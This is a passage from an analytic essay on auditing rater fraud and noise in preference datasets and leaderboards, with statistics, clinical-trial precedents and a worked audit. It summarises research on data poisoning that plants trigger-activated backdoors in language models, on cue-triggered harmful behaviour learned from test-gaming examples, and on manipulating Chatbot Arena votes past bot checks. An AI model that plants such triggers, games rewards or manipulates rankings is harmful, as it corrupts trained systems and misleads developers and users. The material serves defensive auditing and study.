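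A central check exposed one of the best-known frauds in cancer research. In 1990, staff coordinating a group of American breast cancer trials noticed that a hospital in Montreal had sent two versions of one patient's surgical report with different dates. The US Office of Research Integrity later found that the surgeon, Roger Poisson, had falsified or fabricated data 115 times, largely to get ineligible women into the trials. The staff caught him because they happened to have both versions. A monitor who compared the trial form with only the false report would have found that they matched.

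The evidence for statistical fraud detection is mostly retrospective. In 2017, van den Bor and colleagues successfully applied a simple method to data from a trial with a known fraud, but a fraud is easier to find after somebody has exposed it. Central checks also need enough data from each source. A labelling account with 20 entries offers very little to compare, unlike one with 4,000.

### How regulators changed their advice

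In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised sponsors to focus on the most important data and processes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014) quotes the FDA's view that this was more likely to work than routinely visiting every hospital and verifying all the data. The European Medicines Agency published similar advice, also in 2013, and a 2016 revision of the international guideline included targeted visits as a possible approach.

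The latest version, ICH E6(R3), dates from 2025. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), it calls for "a proportionate and risk-based approach to quality management" and allows sponsors to monitor on site, remotely or centrally. Where relevant, sponsors should also set acceptable ranges in advance for the factors that matter most to a trial's quality. These ranges closely resemble the financial auditor's tolerable rate.

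Regulators acted before most of the experimental evidence existed. The FDA issued its advice four years before the ADAMON results, and OPTIMON and TEMPER came later still. The shift hasn't necessarily made monitoring cheap either. *Where monitoring models are heading* (2026), by ICON, a company that runs trials for sponsors, describes a Tufts University survey in which sponsors and monitors reported fewer visits to low-risk hospitals but longer and more frequent visits to high-risk ones.

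### What one more check is worth

An audit has fixed costs, such as writing the instructions, training the checkers and getting access to records, and costs that grow with the number of checks. START, an international HIV trial with 4,371 patients at 196 hospitals, gives an idea of how large both can be. All the hospitals had central and local checks, and researchers randomly assigned some to receive annual visits from monitors as well. According to Klatte, the visits cost about $2.04 million, made up of 16,599 hours of work at $75 an hour and $790,467 in travel. The travel bill would probably have been much the same if the monitors had opened half as many files at each hospital.

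The START trial recorded major violations for 6.4% of patients at the visited hospitals and 3.8% at the others. With about half the patients in each group, the visits found roughly 55 more patients with a major violation, at about $37,000 each. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (Von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues, 2017) reports a cost of $166 per finding across 43 academic studies. Much of the gap arises because those findings included administrative problems while START counted only serious violations, so a cost per problem is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a problem.

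Cutting checks can also move costs elsewhere. In a French study of 126 patients, also in Klatte's review, monitors verified either all the data or only the key items. The shorter check took 140 hours instead of 317 and saved €5,841. But the errors it left behind led to 587 more queries from data managers, which cost €8,922 to resolve, so the shorter check cost €3,081 more overall.

When the aim is to estimate an error rate, each further check adds less than the one before. If 5% of records are wrong and each check takes 51 minutes, as in Lane and colleagues' study, the margins of error for a random sample are:

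| Independent checks | Hours of checking | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | ±4.3 points |
| 200 | 170 | ±3.0 points |
| 400 | 340 | ±2.1 points |
| 800 | 680 | ±1.5 points |
| 1,600 | 1,360 | ±1.1 points |

The first doubling takes 85 hours and narrows the margin by about 1.3 points, while the last takes 680 hours and narrows it by about 0.4. An hour of work in the last doubling therefore narrows the margin by less than a twentieth as much as an hour in the first.

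Fixed costs also affect how many records to check at each place. Suppose reaching a hospital costs a, each patient's file costs c, and ρ is the correlation between patients at the same hospital. If the auditor visits k hospitals and checks m files at each, then

cost = k × (a + c × m), and variance is proportional to [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (k × m).

Multiplying the two cancels k. The product is smallest, and the auditor gets the most precision for the money, when

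m = √[(a/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If the journey and preparation take eight hours and each file takes 51 minutes, the ratio of the two times, a/c, is about 9.4. Brosteanu and colleagues assumed a correlation of up to 0.09 when planning ADAMON. At 0.09, the best number of files to check per hospital is about 10. At a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible for rented labelling accounts, the best number falls to two or three.

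### When to check everything

Falling returns apply to estimating a rate. They don't apply to removing errors, because the thousandth random check is as likely to catch a bad record as the first. If a share p of records is wrong, a check catches a fraction s of those, and each error left in place does damage worth L, then checking one more record pays for itself when

cost of a check < p × s × L.

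If 1% of records are wrong and a check catches 90% of errors, checking every record is worthwhile only if the damage from an error is more than about 111 times the cost of a check. A mistyped height rarely does that much damage, but a missing consent or an unreported death easily can, and checking only a sample would leave most of the affected patients unprotected. ADAMON's reduced method for medium-risk trials followed this logic by confirming every patient's existence and consent and sampling most of the other data.

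Rare fraud is the other good argument for checking everything. If one hospital in 200 invents its patients and the sponsor visits 20 at random, there is a 90% chance that it never visits that hospital. The experiments on reduced monitoring provide little evidence about this risk. START's visits found no fraud, but they covered only about 98 hospitals, so the result is compatible with fraud at up to 3% of hospitals, even if the monitors would have recognised every case. Visits may also deter fraud, and in ADAMON even the hospitals with reduced monitoring knew that auditors were coming.

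Even full checking can miss problems, though. In ADAMON's extensive group, auditors found consent problems in 7% of the patients whose consent the monitors had approved. Monitors can also reach every hospital without checking every patient's file. If a hospital has invented all its patients, a monitor who tries to confirm that a handful exist will probably find out, so short visits to all 200 hospitals would protect better against this kind of fraud than exhaustive visits to 20.

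Whether a developer should check every entry in a preference dataset depends largely on L, which here is the damage one false rating does to the model.

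## How much harm a small share of false ratings does

The damage from one false rating depends on whether the other false ratings err in the same direction. Scattered errors, such as random clicks by bored raters, partly cancel out, while the effects of coordinated entries add up because they all favour the same answer or behaviour. A developer setting a tolerable rate for an audit has to decide which kind of false rating it is worried about.

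Suppose a chatbot wins a share w of its honest comparisons with rivals, and a share e of all the votes on it are false. Its recorded win rate is

(1 − e)w + e/2 if the false votes are random, and

(1 − e)w + e if they all favour the chatbot.

When w is 55% and e is 5%, random votes lower the recorded rate to 54.75%, while coordinated votes raise it to 57.25%, a change nine times as large. Random votes also shrink every chatbot's lead or deficit by the same proportion, so they don't change the order except by chance.

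### False votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-studied case is Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which most reward models also use.

In an early study, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took about 55,000 published votes, assumed they were honest, and replaced some of them. With 10% random votes, two of the three models they followed moved five places in a field of 64, one up and one down. With 1% or 5%, none moved more than two places. Because the models moved in both directions, the changes look like luck among closely ranked models. When 10% of the votes were dishonest ones in a model's favour, each of the three models rose by at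 least four places.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, reports simulations using about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. The 696 votes are 0.04% of the total but 3.5% of the 20,071 votes that the second-ranked model already had. The 3.5% figure is probably more useful, since a model's score depends mainly on the comparisons it took part in.

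Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, removed votes instead of adding them. They searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader, then recalculated the ranking to confirm that it did:

| Ranking | Judges | Removals that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% |
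| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two votes on Chatbot Arena separated two versions of GPT-4. In those votes, the second-place version lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The voters may have been careless, or they may have sincerely preferred the weaker model's answer.

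This is a worst case, because deleting two votes at random would very probably change nothing. The basketball figure also suggests that the fragility comes largely from close contests. If two models are almost tied, very few votes separate them, and their order doesn't mean much. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's more stable ranking to its expert judges and its 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

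The share of false votes a ranking can tolerate depends on how large a difference between models the reader cares about. A few percent won't make a poor model look excellent, but a far smaller share can change which of two excellent models ranks first.

### Votes that nobody can confirm

Chatbot Arena's developers helped with the 2025 simulations and added a note that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. The site already had bot protection, limits on how much one user could vote, and software that looked for unusual voters. The developers were also adding logins and another bot check. These defences make manipulation more expensive, but the researchers concede that the defences can't stop an opponent with enough money. Logins also have a drawback for the site, because people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous.

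The developers' note is only mildly reassuring, because the site's operators can only know about the attempts at manipulation they detect. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past the site's bot checks, making every vote a tie to avoid distorting the ranking. The site may have filtered these votes out later.

Careless votes are even harder to identify. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed students to compare essay-like answers on five criteria, with clear instructions and no time limit. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If conscientious people disagree that much, a vote against the majority isn't evidence of carelessness. Comparing users' overall rankings of the models may work better, since people tend to agree more about those than about single answers.

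LMArena can't check whether votes are genuine by asking the voters. Its *FAQ* promises that votes are anonymous and "not connected to personally identifiable information", and it invites people to vote as often as they like. An out-of-band audit would therefore leave every vote unresolved.

Even with raters' contact details, an auditor would have trouble verifying a single vote. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 Prolific workers compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the study presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They noticed only 9% of the time, and some went on to praise the answer they had just rejected. So if an auditor shows a paid rater one entry and asks whether it was their choice, a yes is weak evidence that it was.

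Arena's ranking code is public and it releases a fraction of its data, according to its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. Outsiders can use these to check the arithmetic, but not who cast the votes. The policy also requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. If 50 coordinated votes were among those 1,000, they would raise a 50% win rate to 52.5%, which is within the ordinary margin of error of 3.1 points.

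(A better-known quarrel, between *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, was about private testing and how often the site showed each company's models, not about false votes.)

### Wrong labels in reward-model training

Scattered errors harm a reward model much less than they harm a close ranking. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced some of the labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data with random ones and trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Its benchmark accuracy was 84.3% with no added noise, 80.4% with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50%, and 53.2% with 100%, which is about what guessing would achieve. If accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the share of random labels, 5% random labels would lower it by about 0.8 points.

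Wu swapped labels instead of randomising them. A swap does about twice the damage, because a random click agrees with the label it replaces half the time, so 10% swapped labels are comparable to 20% random clicks. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer shrank much faster. It took 16% wrong labels to halve that gap in a small reward model (86 million parameters) and 33% in a larger one (2 billion).

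The Bradley–Terry formula explains why false ratings shrink the gap between two answers' scores before they reduce accuracy. If honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, A's score is 2 points higher. Replacing 20% of the ratings with random clicks lowers the recorded preference to about 80% and the gap to about 1.4 points. A still has the higher score, so an accuracy test based only on which answer scores higher shows no change.

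The loss matters when the reward model has to pick the best of many answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used reward models with different amounts of corruption to choose among them. The benefit of choosing shrank as the corruption grew, and with half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. The corrupted models' own scores still kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem.

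The harm also depends on which pairs have the wrong labels. When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the small model's preferences flipped in 40% of cases, almost as often as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%). Swapping the labels on the most clear-cut 30% flipped only 23%. A rater who reads the easy questions and guesses on the hard ones may therefore do more harm than you would expect from the number of guesses.

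Preference data from honest raters already contain a lot of disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that a statistical tool flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 human labels (39%) in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, as potentially wrong. This does not show who made the flagged labels, and many of them probably record an unusual opinion. Wu's Prolific workers agreed with the same dataset's labels only 56% of the time. If a further 2% of the labels in such data were random clicks, they would be almost impossible to notice.

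Much larger errors have gone unnoticed too. According to Wu, correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

On this evidence, a tolerable rate of 5% for scattered random clicks looks defensible. However, Wu's larger reward model is small by current standards, and the experiment used it to choose among finished answers, not to train a chatbot. Training gives a model many more chances to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so the same share of errors could do more harm.

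### When a few hundred examples are enough

Coordinated data can change a model at shares far below any in those experiments. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest test so far, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally.

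The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. The 250 bad documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. An effect like this depends on the number of bad documents and hardly at all on their share, so a tolerable rate expressed as a percentage is no use against it.

Souly and colleagues ran their main experiments on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text taken mostly from the web. They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. The number of bad examples decided the outcome there, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. They didn't test preference data. Work from 2023 and 2024 had shown that bad preference data can implant hidden behaviour, but they note that those studies didn't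 examine how the result changes with the proportion of bad entries.

So it isn't known whether 250 false ratings would be dangerous. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model to imitate, whereas a rater who picks A or B makes one choice between texts somebody else supplied. That suggests it would take more ratings to do the same damage, though nobody seems to have measured how many. The team also didn't show that the hidden behaviour would survive the later stages of realistic training, and in one of their experiments further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

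Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data instead of diluting it. In one harmless demonstration, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples containing obsolete bird names. The model then answered general questions in the manner of the 19th century 8.1% of the time when a cue from those examples was present. When they repeated the training with 20,000 ordinary bird examples added, the 600 made up only 3% of the data, but the rate rose to 71.9%. Without the cue, the rate stayed low.

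They attribute this to the contrast that the clean examples provide. A model trained only on the odd examples cannot connect their oddness with the cue, because every example contains both. In a more worrying experiment, which used examples of gaming a test, adding clean data raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, again only when the cue was present.

A minimum number of bad examples was still needed. In a similar test on a second model, 100 examples instead of 600 produced the old-fashioned manner only 7.7% of the time. Both models were small, and neither learned from preference data. Even so, a developer who trains a test model on one suspicious batch and sees nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch will be harmless in the full dataset.

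### How a random sample misses them

Suppose a preference dataset has 500,000 entries, of which 250 are part of a coordinated effort. (The number is borrowed from the pretraining study only for illustration.) That is an invalid share of 0.05%. The chance that 600 random checks miss all 250 is

(1 − 250/500,000)^600 = 0.9995^600 ≈ 0.74.

| Random checks | Chance of missing all 250 | Invalid entries a clean result can't rule out |
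|---|---|---|
| 300 | 86% | about 5,000 |
| 600 | 74% | about 2,500 |
| 3,000 | 22% | about 500 |
| 6,000 | 5% | about 250 |

The last column applies the 3/n rule. After 600 clean checks, the developer can correctly say that under 0.5% of the entries are invalid, which would meet almost any tolerable rate. But 0.5% of this dataset is 2,500 entries, ten times the size of the coordinated group.

Even 6,000 checks would most likely find only a few of the 250. With 600 checks, an audit that finds any will usually find just one, and a single refuted entry looks the same whether it came from a bored rater or an organised group.

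A provenance audit would also miss some coordinated entries, because it doesn't catch deliberate sabotage by genuine raters. A developer worried about this needs other defences, such as limiting how many entries one account can contribute, looking for accounts whose choices are unusually alike, and testing the finished model for strange behaviour. The developer can still use a random sample to find out whether ordinary fraud is common.

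### Whether undisclosed AI ratings do harm

Ratings that people have secretly copied from a chatbot are neither random nor, usually, malicious. Researchers disagree about how much they matter.

The case for tolerating ratings that come from chatbots is that a chatbot may judge better than the rater it replaces. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 in which AI labels were more accurate or more consistent than human ones, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. In Skywork's comparison, people with AI tools matched the reference labels more often than people without them. A rater who clicks at random adds only noise, so on factual questions the developer may be better off if that rater asks a chatbot instead. Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on AI judges were no more fragile overall than those based on people.

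The main technical objection to copied ratings is that they share the same mistakes. Suppose careful raters are wrong about 20% of pairs, independently of one another, and a chatbot is wrong about 15%. The majority of three careful raters is wrong about 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), and the majority of five about 5.8%. If all the raters copied the chatbot, the majority would be wrong 15% of the time, however many raters there were. The developer would get worse labels even though the chatbot is more accurate than any one rater. Because the mistakes are consistent, a reward model is also more likely to learn them as if they were preferences.

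A chatbot's verdict can also depend on how the rater asks for it. Wu had AI models choose between two answers and then pressed them to switch. The typical model switched about 91% of the time. A rater who asks "Isn't B better?" may get their own guess back with a more convincing explanation.

The other objection applies even if the chatbot is always right about the facts. Developers buy human ratings partly to learn what people value, and Zhang and colleagues argue that AI answers defeat this purpose when a task depends on subjective judgement. If a developer pays 500 Spaniards to say which joke is funnier and a third of them ask ChatGPT, the dataset misrepresents what Spaniards find funny. The same problem affects tests of AI judges. Zhao and colleagues point out that popular automatic benchmarks are validated by their agreement with Chatbot Arena's voters. If some of those voters were copying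 a chatbot, an AI judge could appear to match human preferences more closely than it does.

Secrecy makes both problems worse. A developer who knows that a rating came from an AI can label it, give it less weight, or buy the same rating from the AI company for much less. None of these studies measured what happens to a reward model when a known share of its human raters secretly copy a chatbot, so the size of the harm is a matter of judgement. If raters copy a few percent of factual comparisons, the harm is probably small, and the copying could even help. For questions of taste, politics or morals, the developer is paying for people's own opinions, so it has good reason to set a much lower tolerable rate.

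## A worked audit of a preference dataset

Suppose a developer buys 500,000 comparisons, made through 4,000 accounts, to train a general-purpose chatbot. The developer's software has flagged 400 accounts for signs such as odd working hours or an internet address shared with other accounts. The flagged accounts supplied 100,000 of the comparisons. Most of the questions are factual or practical, so the developer is mainly worried about scattered false ratings, and it sets a tolerable rate of 5% before checking anything. The developer, data and results are invented, but the costs are based on published prices.

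### Drawing the accounts

The developer can make about 600 checks. It decides to check 200 flagged accounts and 400 others, so that the flagged group gets a third of the checks even though it makes up a fifth of the data.

Within each group, the developer selects accounts the way financial auditors select invoices in monetary-unit sampling, so an account's chance of selection is proportional to its number of entries. The developer takes every 500th entry in the flagged group and every 1,000th in the other, and checks the account each one came from. No account is selected twice, because no flagged account has more than 500 entries and no other account has more than 1,000.

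The share of invalid accounts in each group's sample therefore estimates the share of that group's entries that are invalid. For now, the developer treats each account as wholly valid or wholly invalid.

### What happens on a call

The company that pays the raters sends their contact details directly to the developer, because a vendor that controls the contact list can decide who answers. The developer then invites each rater to a paid video call, ideally within two weeks of the work. The callers don't know which accounts have flags, so the flags can't influence how they interpret a hesitant answer.

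The rater first shows an identity document, and the caller compares the name with the payment company's record. The caller then asks open questions about what the rater worked on last month, at what time of day and for how long, and what the instructions said to do when both answers were bad. The caller has the platform's log of three sessions from the account but doesn't reveal its contents. A match between the log and the rater's unprompted description supports both, which matters because the log comes from the vendor.

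The developer writes down the rules for each outcome before the first call:

- An account is confirmed if the identity matches and the description fits at least two of the three sessions.
- It is refuted if the person says that they didn't do the work or that somebody else did a sizeable part of it, or if they can't describe tasks that the account performed for weeks.
- Everything else is unresolved, including refusals, missed appointments and vague answers.

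A refusal doesn't count as an admission, because some people dislike video calls and others may reasonably suspect that a stranger asking for their passport is a scammer.

### Rating the same items again

At the end of the call, the rater shares their screen and judges ten comparisons from the account's history without seeing the earlier choices. Only this part of the call tests whether the original judgements were the rater's own, since someone who copied a chatbot can still describe the work well.

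Consistency is a weak test of any one rater, because honest raters contradict themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%). One PRISM rater saw the same exchange three times ("Hello" followed by an offer of help) and scored it 10, 50 and 100. People who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of the contradictions.

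A 15-point change on a scale may not reverse a choice between A and B, so these figures don't show how often honest raters would switch. Suppose honest raters repeat 80% of their choices, and someone who never saw the items would match 65% of the recorded choices because the better answer is often obvious. If the developer failed everyone who matched on six items or fewer, it would catch 49% of the people who never saw the items and wrongly fail 12% of the honest raters. The developer therefore never rejects an account on this evidence alone.

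Removing inconsistent raters would also change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A developer that removed such raters to control fraud would make its chatbot stricter without deciding to.

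The repeated choices are more useful when the developer averages them over many accounts. Suppose honest raters repeat 80% of their choices, strangers match 65%, and the accounts that passed the interview match 78.5%. The share of original choices that weren't the rater's own is then about

(80 − 78.5) / (80 − 65) = 10%.

With roughly 4,200 repeated choices, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The result also depends heavily on the 80% figure, which the developer would have to measure on raters it had watched make both the original and the repeated choices. If the true figure were 79%, the estimate would fall to under 4%. The developer therefore reports this estimate separately and uses the interviews for its main result.

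### The results

| Group | Share of entries | Accounts checked | Confirmed | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20% | 200 | 105 | 45 | 50 |
| Others | 80% | 400 | 312 | 8 | 80 |

Among the accounts that the developer could resolve, 45 of 150 flagged ones were invalid (30%), and so were 8 of 320 others (2.5%). Giving each group its share of the entries produces the estimate:

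0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 6% + 2% = 8%.

That is about 40,000 invalid entries, of which 30,000 are in the flagged accounts.

For the margin of error, the developer squares each group's weight, multiplies it by that group's variance, and adds the two:

√(0.2² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 150 + 0.8² × 0.025 × 0.975 / 320) = 1.02 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 10%. This interval is slightly too wide because the formula assumes the developer checked only a small part of the flagged accounts, when it checked half of them.

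The interval lies above the tolerable rate of 5%, so the dataset fails. But the calculation leaves out the 130 of 600 accounts that did not reply, and it is correct only if those accounts are as likely to be valid as the ones that did.

### The accounts that never replied

The developer can drop that assumption and see how much the answer changes. If all the unresolved accounts are valid, the invalid shares are 22.5% (45 out of 200) and 2% (8 out of 400), and the overall share is 6.1%. If they are all invalid, the shares are 47.5% (95 out of 200) and 22% (88 out of 400), and the overall share is 27.1%.

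The gap between 6.1% and 27.1% is 21 points, which is exactly the weighted share of unresolved accounts (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 20%). This follows from a simple identity:

invalid share = (invalid share among resolved × share resolved) + (invalid share among unresolved × share unresolved).

The audit measures everything on the right except the invalid share among the unresolved, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the developer drew 2,400 accounts instead of 600 and got the same reply rates, the sampling margin would fall from 2 points to 1, but the gap would still be 21 points.

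*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this reasoning to election polls. One New York Times/Siena poll in the summer of 2024 reached 1,532 voters after trying more than 113,000, and reported a margin of 2.8 points. If nothing is known about the people who didn't answer, the paper's formula gives a total margin of about 49 points for a two-candidate race, so the poll alone gives almost no information. Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the middle of the range, which minimizes the worst possible error. In this audit, the middle is 16.6%, with a total margin of 10.7 points that would only fall to 10.5 with an unlimited sample.

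Few people would want to report 16.6%, though, because it treats half the unresolved accounts as invalid, even in a group where only 2.5% of the resolved ones were. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds like these for missing survey answers in 1953 but gave them up because they were often so wide. On the other hand, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that assuming the missing answers resemble the others gives a single figure but may make the result much less credible. That warning seems right for this audit, because people who sold their accounts have an obvious reason to avoid a call. The developer should publish the 8% together with the range from 6.1% to 27.1%.

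If unresolved accounts count as invalid, no dataset with 21% of its entries unresolved could meet the 5% tolerable rate, even if every rater who answered was genuine. A developer that wants to use this strict rule has to plan for a reply rate well above 95%, or accept a weaker assumption and state it openly.

### Narrowing the range

The surest way to narrow the range is to get more replies. The developer offers each of the 130 missing raters a larger payment, evening appointments and a choice of language. Suppose it then resolves 30 more of the flagged accounts, 12 of them invalid, and 60 of the others, 4 of them invalid. The range becomes 8.1% to 14.1%.

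The lower end has risen because accounts that replied late were invalid more often than those that replied early. Among the late accounts, 40% of the flagged ones and 6.7% of the others were invalid, compared with 30% and 2.5% among the early ones. The 40 accounts that still haven't replied may have an even higher invalid rate. The developer had only suspected this and now has some evidence for it.

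At this stage, an unflagged account is worth more effort than a flagged one. Each unflagged account represents 0.2% of all entries (80% divided by 400), so resolving one narrows the range by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for a flagged account. Unflagged accounts contribute 16 of the original 21 points.

Knowing why accounts are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) uses a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because the data collectors had been careless or the person had moved away. The analysis treats those gaps as unrelated to whether the person had HIV and applies the worst case only to the rest. If 20 of the developer's 50 missing flagged accounts and 40 of the 80 other missing accounts were missing for reasons similarly unrelated to what the audit measures, the developer could leave those 60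 out of the sample, and the original range would narrow to between 6.8% and 19.0%.

The developer has to be strict about which reasons for a failed call it accepts as innocent. It can safely leave out a call that failed because the developer's own interpreter was ill, but not one that failed because the phone number no longer works, since a person who has sold their account might also leave behind a dead number.

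It can also make a weaker assumption than that the missing accounts are just like the rest. For example, it could assume that unresolved accounts are at least as likely to be invalid as resolved ones in the same group, but at most twice as likely. The range is then 8.0% to 9.9%. This is much narrower than 6.1% to 27.1%, but mostly because of the assumed limit of twice. If the limit is four times, the upper end rises to 12.7%.

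### Impostors who pass the interview

Someone who has rented out an account might study the instructions before the call, or a tasker might take the call in the owner's name with a convincing document. Honest raters can also fail because they have forgotten the work. Suppose the interview catches 80% of invalid accounts and passes 98% of valid ones. The correction formula for an imperfect detector then gives

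(0.08 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.78 = 7.7%.

The total hardly changes because the missed impostors and the wrongly refuted raters nearly cancel out. The estimates for the two groups change much more, rising from 30% to 36% in the flagged group and falling from 2.5% to 0.6% in the other. If the error rates are right, about six of the eight refuted accounts in the unflagged group belong to honest people who were bad at describing their work. The developer should check those accounts again before anyone loses pay.

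It can measure the error rates by staging interviews. It hires 50 people to pose as the owners of accounts they have never used, coaches them from the public instructions, and mixes them in with 100 raters whose work it has watched. Suppose the callers catch 40 of the impostors and pass 98 of the genuine raters. Catching 40 of 50 is compatible with a sensitivity between about 66% and 90%, which would put the corrected share between 6.8% and 9.4%. Passing 98 of 100 is compatible with a specificity between about 93% and 99.8%, which would put the corrected share between 1.4% and 9.8%. Because the uncertainty about specificity has the larger effect, any further money for staged interviews should go mostly to genuine raters.

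### Accounts that several people use

So far, this example has treated each account as entirely valid or entirely invalid, but real accounts can be mixed. A student might do most of the work and let a brother take over during exams. Under the interview rules, auditors would mark that account as refuted if the brother did a sizeable part of the work, and probably as confirmed if he did little.

To allow for this, the developer gives each account a score between 0 and 1 for the share of its entries that are invalid. It draws several sessions from the account, with chances proportional to their entries, and tries to establish who worked in each one from the rater's description, the device in the log and the payment records. Suppose it finds the following among the 470 resolved accounts:

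| | Flagged | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted, wholly invalid | 25 | 4 |
| Refuted, 40% invalid on average | 20 | 4 |
| Confirmed, 20% invalid on average | 15 | 16 |
| Confirmed, wholly valid | 90 | 296 |

The average score for the flagged accounts is (25 + 20 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.2) / 150, or 24%. For the other accounts, it is (4 + 4 × 0.4 + 16 × 0.2) / 320, or 2.75%. With the usual weights, the invalid share is 7.0% instead of 8%.

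The correction could have gone the other way, because treating refuted accounts as wholly invalid had raised the first estimate, while treating confirmed accounts as wholly valid had lowered it. If the developer had looked for shared use only in the refuted accounts, it would have reported 5.8%. It also has to examine sessions from confirmed accounts, which is tedious and easy to skip.

The margin of error is now about 1.6 points, assuming every account in a row has that row's average score. The developer calculates it from how much the scores vary between accounts. This already allows for entries from the same account tending to have the same result, so the developer doesn't need a separate design effect. The margin is narrower than before because scores of 0.2 and 0.4 are closer to the average than scores of 1.

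### What the audit costs

At an assumed $40 per account, checking 600 accounts costs $24,000, and checking all 4,000 would cost $160,000. The $40 is made up as follows:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's time | 30 minutes at $31 an hour | $15.50 |
| Caller's time, with notes and scheduling | 45 minutes at $25 an hour | $18.75 |
| Identity document and selfie | Published price | $1.50 |
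| Messages and repeat attempts | Guess | $4.25 |

The $1.50 comes from the payments company Stripe's price list, *The easiest way to verify identities*. Stripe also looks up American social security numbers for 50 cents each. Confirming a name is therefore very cheap, and nearly all the money goes to finding out who did the work.

The $31 is the vendor Mercor's average for early 2026, given in *AI Trainer Salary*. It's a reasonable middle figure in a market with no standard price. The job board AITraining.jobs showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026), but advertised rates may not match what generalists earn. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor closed a Meta project that paid $21 an hour and invited its workers to join a very similar one at $16. One Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch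 that the real rate was around $4 an hour once all the unpaid time was included.

Experts can make the audit much more expensive. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same job board, lists a median of $180 an hour for medical work at one platform and $37 at another. Half an hour of a doctor's time at the higher rate would raise the cost per account from $40 to about $115, and the developer might also need a caller who can judge whether what the doctor says makes sense.

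The $24,000 excludes the 150 staged interviews, which cost another $6,000 at the same rate, and the extra $60 spent on each of the 130 missing raters, which adds $7,800. That brings the audit to about $38,000, not counting lawyers and training. The calls alone would take one person about 11 weeks, so a developer in a hurry needs several callers.

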